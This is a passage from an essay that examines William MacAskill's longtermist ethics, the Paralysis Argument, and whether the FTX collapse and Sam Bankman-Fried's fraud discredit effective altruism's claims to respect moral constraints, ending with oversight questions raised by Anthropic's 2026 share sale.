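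This gives Doug the answer he wanted, but the reasoning that permits his lie would also permit a longtermist to kill, which is a problem for anyone relying on an absolute ban on killing. The more lives are at stake, the less credence the second comparison needs, and with trillions of lives it needs almost none.

### Wrongs that backfire

MacAskill's other argument applies even to pure consequentialists. He told 80,000 Hours that when people do bad things for a greater good, history suggests that it "doesn't go well", so they too should stick to cooperative, common-sense ways of doing good. His example was the extreme wing of the animal rights movement, whose members sent bombs in the post to MPs and others. He thinks this was wrong in itself and also did the movement great damage.

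The forum post *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* contains a more gruesome example, in which someone calculates that the world would be better if they murdered their rivals and harvested their organs. Acting on such crude calculations would be "predictably disastrous". A utilitarian who refuses to act on them for that reason is still trying to do the most good.

This argument gets stronger as the future gets larger, unlike a fixed penalty. Suppose a killing has a 10% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million and a 90% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it raises the risk by 0.8 in a million, which is an expected loss of 6.4 million lives if eight trillion are at stake. If the future is a thousand times larger, so is the expected loss.

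The argument then depends on the odds of backfiring. Someone who puts the odds at 60% to 40% in favour of the killing reaches the opposite conclusion, and people who commit atrocities tend to be confident in their plans. The argument works best as a reason to distrust one's own calculations, especially when they favour something that almost everyone would condemn. It gives a consequentialist no reason to regret a wrong that worked. The evidence is also weaker than MacAskill and Wiblin make it sound. Wiblin's claim that political revolutions involving horrific acts backfire "basically 100% of the time" is too strong, and an undiscovered fraud wouldn't appear in the history books.

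MacAskill adds that a hopeful vision of the future doesn't justify every means of reaching it. Longtermists often have no detailed utopia in mind beyond a world where people are happier and reason better. He made a similar point about charity on Conversations with Tyler, saying that he thinks it is good for people to give but doesn't think we should lock up those who don't. Wiblin said in August 2022 that it was very hard to find anyone who advocated atrocities for the sake of the future, even if "in some sense their philosophy might imply it". This is a good reply to critics who accuse longtermists of wanting to commit crimes. Singer worried instead about followers who adopt the vision without the constraints, and MacAskill can do little about them except keep repeating the constraints.

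### The Paralysis Argument

A ban on harming people doesn't require anyone to help them. Bramble points out that MacAskill's constraints would still allow huge sacrifices for the distant future at the expense of people today who lack decent healthcare, education or food. On this view, the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters a great deal.

Yet three years before the book, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) had argued in *The Paralysis Argument* that this distinction leads to absurd results. Their example starts with a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. Your car slightly delays other people, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so your drive may well cause a different child to be born. That child will affect the timing of other conceptions, and within a few generations a great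 many people will exist who wouldn't have if you had stayed at home.

Some of the people who exist because of your trip to buy milk will kill someone in a car. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one in a hundred of these drivers will be involved in a fatal crash. Over time, your trip may cause thousands of deaths. You have no reason to think it will cause more deaths than it prevents, since the people who would otherwise have existed would have crashed their cars too.

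For a consequentialist, the two groups of deaths cancel out in expectation. Most non-consequentialists can't say this, because they think reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are rushing to save five people from the tide and can reach them only by driving over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must let the five drown. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of magic dice. If you roll them, you get a dollar and either save a life or kill someone, depending on the result. A non-consequentialist should refuse to roll, and driving to the supermarket is like rolling the dice over and over.

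Suppose that causing a death counts ten times as much as preventing one. If a drive to buy milk causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, it scores −9,000, and the benefit of having milk can't make up for that. Saving a child's life doesn't help either, since the child will go on to affect even more people. If you sit still, people will die in accidents anyway, but you will have allowed their deaths rather than caused them. Retreating to a bunker in Utah doesn't solve the problem, because buying it, travelling there and stocking it with food would also affect other people. It seems you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life.

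MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and that non-consequentialists must therefore give something up. They argue against ignoring effects that nobody can foresee, because there is no sensible place to draw the line. Even if you may press a button that has a tiny chance of killing one person, it doesn't follow that you may press one with the same chance of killing a million. They also don't think it matters that other people's choices come between an act and the harm. An arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator does harm, even though someone else uses them.

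A more promising objection is that the drive doesn't make anyone worse off *in prospect*. Each person is as likely to benefit from it as to suffer, so nobody has grounds to complain in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen reply by imagining a town that buys an ambulance with a computer that will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients. They think buying it would be wrong even though it could improve everyone's chances of survival. Their intuition is reasonable, but the drive is not much like this ambulance. The town knows how the ambulance will kill people and could buy one that doesn't, whereas the driver has no idea how the drive will kill anyone and has no safer way to live an ordinary life.

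MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. The benefits of buying milk can't outweigh thousands of accidental deaths caused as a side effect, but the benefits of reducing the risk of a catastrophic pandemic might, because they are as vast as the side effects. Under this duty, you could do only what serves the long-term future, so you would have to organise your whole life around it. This doesn't trouble MacAskill and Mogensen, who have never seen much merit in the objection that consequentialism is too demanding. They worry instead that consequentialism leaves out constraints.

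Their response nonetheless makes constraints look weaker. A non-consequentialist escapes paralysis by letting the good of the long-term future outweigh the many deaths they cause. In the example above, lowering extinction risk by one in a million would add eight million expected lives to a score of −9,000. If that gain makes it permissible to cause 1,000 deaths by driving to work at a biosecurity laboratory, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also permit murdering one person.

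A non-consequentialist could reply that murder is different because the killer intends the victim's death. A constraint against intentional harm would still forbid murder, theft and fraud, and it wouldn't lead to paralysis, because people who drive to the shops don't intend to cause a car crash in the next century. But it wouldn't explain why you may not drive over the person on the path, whose death you foresee but don't intend. That would need a further constraint against harming people you can see in your way, and this constraint would have to exclude the strangers who will die as a result of your trip to the shops.

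## Did the collapse of FTX discredit MacAskill's replies?

In November 2022, three months after *What We Owe the Future* came out, the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the biggest donors to longtermist causes. Bankman-Fried had met MacAskill in 2012, while he was a student at MIT and wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he could do more for animals by "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. Bankman-Fried went into finance, co-founded a trading firm called Alameda Research and then started FTX. FTX lent its customers' deposits to Alameda, which lost a lot of the money, and when customers rushed to withdraw their savings, FTX couldn't pay them. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence.

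MacAskill was also an unpaid adviser to FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, until the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Crary records in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that the fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, his main organisation, and about $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised.

MacAskill responded on Twitter within days of the collapse, and the philosophy blog Daily Nous reprinted the main tweets in *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*. He did not yet know for certain what had happened, but he wrote that if there had been fraud, the people responsible had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said that a clear-thinking effective altruist "should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", and posted passages from his book to show that he had said so before. He also admitted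 that he used to consider worries about the misuse of these ideas speculative, and that he had probably been wrong.

### Can a movement with utilitarian roots reject this reasoning?

Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, didn't think it was contradictory for a movement inspired by Peter Singer's utilitarianism to claim to respect common-sense moral constraints, though he could see why people wondered about it. Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have tried to show that their theory recommends much the same conduct as common sense. Effective altruists also don't have to be utilitarians, and can try to do as much good as possible while refusing to violate anyone's rights.

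Weinberg doubted whether MacAskill believed in the constraints. In one of the passages he posted, MacAskill says that it is "plausibly" wrong to do harm even for the sake of the best outcome. Weinberg thought that any good moral philosopher could find counterexamples to this "in a heartbeat", and that MacAskill therefore probably didn't accept it, at least in such a simple form.

MacAskill doesn't regard moral constraints as absolute, since he thinks enough lives can outweigh them, but a person can sincerely believe in constraints that can be outweighed. The main problem is that his case for them rests partly on moral uncertainty, which is less persuasive to someone who is surer of utilitarianism than he is.

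Bankman-Fried seems to have been more certain than MacAskill. Avram Hiller, commenting on Weinberg's post, pointed to a March 2022 interview in which Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried much the same double-or-nothing bet, at 51% to 49%, that Cowen put to MacAskill. Bankman-Fried accepted, with a small caveat, and was willing to keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance that anything survives all ten is about one in 840. MacAskill turned the bet down at those odds, so his moral uncertainty makes a practical difference, but only to people who share it.

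### The exceptions in the 2017 article

Other critics thought MacAskill had supplied an excuse himself. He and Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which the organisation first published in June 2017. They argue that "in the vast majority of cases" it is a mistake to take a seriously harmful job for the greater good, and they give a banker who commits fraud as an example of impermissible harm. But they add that almost all ethicists think rights are "not absolute", and that most would agree to killing one person to save 100,000. They also mention Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and saved 1,200 of his Jewish workers.

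MacAskill and Todd have revised the article since the collapse. They now rule out committing fraud while earning to give, and refer to the charges against Bankman-Fried. Critics were already quoting the fraudulent banker and the 100,000 lives in November 2022, so MacAskill and Todd didn't add either in response to the scandal.

In the current version, they put rough numbers on the exceptions. They have the impression that many people think a harm becomes permissible when the benefits are 100 times as large. People with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and people with stricter views might want over 1,000. Below the threshold, the relevant questions are whether you would be harming people as a means to your end, whether they consent, and whether you would be exploiting them or treating them unjustly. Fraud clearly fails these tests, since FTX's customers hadn't agreed to lend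 Alameda anything.

But a donor could easily believe he was above the threshold. MacAskill and Todd estimate that a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation does 80 times as much good as a dollar given to a random American. If taking a dollar from an American does as much harm as giving one does good, then stealing it to buy malaria nets does 80 times as much good as harm. That is a little under the main threshold but well over the one for consequentialists. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as nets do. That would make the ratio 320,000 to one, which is above every threshold in the article.

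MacAskill and Todd would reply that this leaves out most of the harm. They apply the thresholds only to benefits you are highly confident of, after allowing for hidden harms, and the first they list is that you may ruin the reputation of your whole movement. They also warn that people overestimate the good they will do, and should be especially careful when they stand to gain money or status themselves. The collapse of FTX supports these warnings, since the Future Fund couldn't honour many of its grants and effective altruism's reputation suffered badly. The article therefore condemns what Bankman-Fried did, but mainly through its warnings about miscalculation, because a right that gives way at 100 to one won't stop somebody who trusts his own estimates.

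The criticism that FTX's business had visible problems apart from the secret fraud seems to me harder to answer. FTX's 2022 Super Bowl advertisement urged people to invest in crypto even if they didn't understand it, and Bankman-Fried had publicly compared parts of the industry to a Ponzi scheme. Anyone who asked MacAskill and Todd's questions about consent and exploitation could have seen a problem with the business before the collapse. Yet 80,000 Hours was still using Bankman-Fried's testimonial in its guide to earning to give when FTX collapsed.

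### One man or an ideology?

Crary calls the fraud "a sideshow to the main event". She thinks longtermism would be corrupt even if all its donors obeyed the law, because longtermists take the existing economic system for granted, flatter the people who got rich from it and draw money away from movements that want to change it. She makes this criticism of both weak and strong longtermism.

If Crary is right, the collapse of FTX adds little to the case against longtermism. MacAskill's constraints don't answer her main charge, since someone can respect everyone's rights and still do nothing about unjust institutions. He does call for systemic change in his book, and says that companies like Shell need to go out of business. Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because he recommends achieving it by donating to effective charities.

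Crary is less convincing when she writes that preventing extinction would, for longtermists, justify "almost any means". This follows only if a large enough benefit makes any act permissible, a consequentialist claim in which MacAskill refuses to place full confidence. She says that even longtermists who oppose extreme measures offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against this conclusion. She may be right that the safeguards are too weak, but she mentions moral uncertainty only in passing and doesn't show why it fails as a safeguard.

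Émile Torres blames effective altruism for the fraud more directly, writing in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried. Torres says earning to give teaches people that they may take part in something immoral as long as it brings in more money for approved charities.

This is a poor description of the 2017 article, but Bankman-Fried had his lunch with MacAskill five years before it appeared. In a blog post, MacAskill (2013) defended going into corporate law to earn money for charity, against the objection that such work helps big business and makes the poor worse off. Defending a lawful career is very different from defending theft, but it does encourage people to weigh the harm they do at work against the good they do with their salary. Torres is right that this habit can be dangerous.

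MacAskill told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2024 that he didn't think longtermism was to blame, because people could use more immediate causes to justify extreme behaviour too. He also said that effective altruism's leaders had consistently warned that the ends don't justify the means.

He is right about near-term causes. The malaria calculation already gives a ratio of 80 to one without counting anyone in the future, and Bankman-Fried started out wanting to help animals. But this defence of longtermism extends the suspicion to effective altruism as a whole, and the temptation is surely stronger when the ratio is 320,000 to one.

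The warnings were also real, but writing that fraud is wrong achieves little if nobody checks whether the richest donor is committing it. The warnings don't seem to have affected how people treated Bankman-Fried. Crary cites reports that effective altruists were debating his ethics in 2018, yet he was one of the movement's heroes four years later.

### What can the case show?

Blaming a doctrine for the fraud requires knowing what Bankman-Fried believed, and the evidence is unclear. Shortly after the collapse, Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He said yes, though not all of it. Weinberg at first took this to mean that Bankman-Fried's effective altruism was a front, which would largely clear the movement of blame.

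Eden Lin replied in the comments on Daily Nous that Piper had just reminded Bankman-Fried of saying, in an earlier conversation, that you shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good. On Lin's reading, Bankman-Fried was admitting that this claim was insincere. He could then have been a true believer who only pretended to accept side constraints, which would be much worse for MacAskill. Another commenter, Joseph Rachiele, pointed out that Bankman-Fried had also said in the earlier conversation that there must be "some line", and thought he hadn't retracted this in the messages. Weinberg added a note calling Lin's interpretation plausible.

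MacAskill told Harris that he didn't think FTX's collapse came from a long con or a calculated bet for the greater good. He thought the decisions made too little sense for that, and attributed them mainly to hubris. He may well be right, but ideas can still influence someone acting from hubris. A man who thinks he is cleverer than everyone else is also likely to trust his own estimate that the benefits of breaking a rule are a hundred times the harms.

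Even if longtermism did influence Bankman-Fried, that wouldn't make it false. Future people would still matter, and there could still be trillions of them. Weinberg makes the same point about other moral theories, whose crude versions also tend to be the popular ones. We don't expect people to stop believing in God because some believers thought he had sent them on a murderous crusade.

Promoting a true theory could still be a bad idea. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, whom Weinberg quotes, complains that when utilitarian ideas lead to disaster, utilitarians blame misguided followers or the wrong kind of utilitarianism, and never ask whether utilitarian thinking itself causes trouble in practice. He finds this peculiar, because the risk that people will misuse a theory is one of the consequences of spreading it. MacAskill wrote for a mass audience, so by his own standards he has to take into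 account what careless readers might do.

MacAskill can reply that most of his readers do a lot of good. He often mentions the more than 9,000 people who have pledged part of their income to charity and live fairly normal lives. But Bankman-Fried cost his customers billions of dollars, and longtermists in particular shouldn't ignore a harm because it is rare.

The case does support MacAskill's claim that wrongs committed for the greater good tend to backfire. If Bankman-Fried meant to help the causes he funded, he failed badly.

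### From warnings to oversight

MacAskill has since put more weight on institutions. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, the political theorist Yascha Mounk asked him whether the scandal had changed his mind about how easily money corrupts people, and MacAskill said it had. He called his connection with Bankman-Fried a matter of "great shame" and blamed "the corruption of power and success". He argued that we should never rely on a good person to behave well when they have great power and temptation, and should instead insist on oversight and checks and balances.

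I think this is a better answer than the one he gave in 2022. Moral uncertainty and side constraints only restrain people who accept them, whereas an independent board or auditor can stop someone who doesn't. The new answer also partly addresses Schliesser's complaint, since it treats misuse as something to plan for. MacAskill was talking mainly about the crypto world, but as Crary points out, large donors to charity often have little oversight too.

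MacAskill also relies less on the far future than he did in the book. He told Harris that the best criticism of longtermism he had heard since the book came out was that AI might be dangerous soon enough to matter on ordinary grounds, not an objection about tiny probabilities. He told Mounk that work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war might benefit people alive today about as much as malaria nets do, and that future generations are a further reason to do it. This makes his recommendations look less fanatical, but mainly because they depend less on longtermism.

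The question of oversight became pressing again in autumn 2026, when the AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public and many of its employees became very rich on paper. Several of Anthropic's leaders have ties to effective altruism, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, remarks that utilitarians can often convince themselves that self-serving actions are for the general good. MacAskill and Todd had warned against the same temptation.

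In a Sunday Times interview on 29 November 2026, MacAskill called the share sale "a huge unlock of charitable money". In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, Schliesser, who blogs as nescio13 (2026), described the interview as celebratory and complained that the interviewer never asked whether effective altruism had also helped to bring humanity closer to extinction. He added that he criticised only MacAskill's longtermism, and was happy that his effective altruist friends could "feel vindicated" after Bankman-Fried. But other donors' generosity doesn't prove an argument any more than one donor's fraud refutes it. The new money also gives a few people the kind of power that MacAskill told Mounk nobody should have unchecked.
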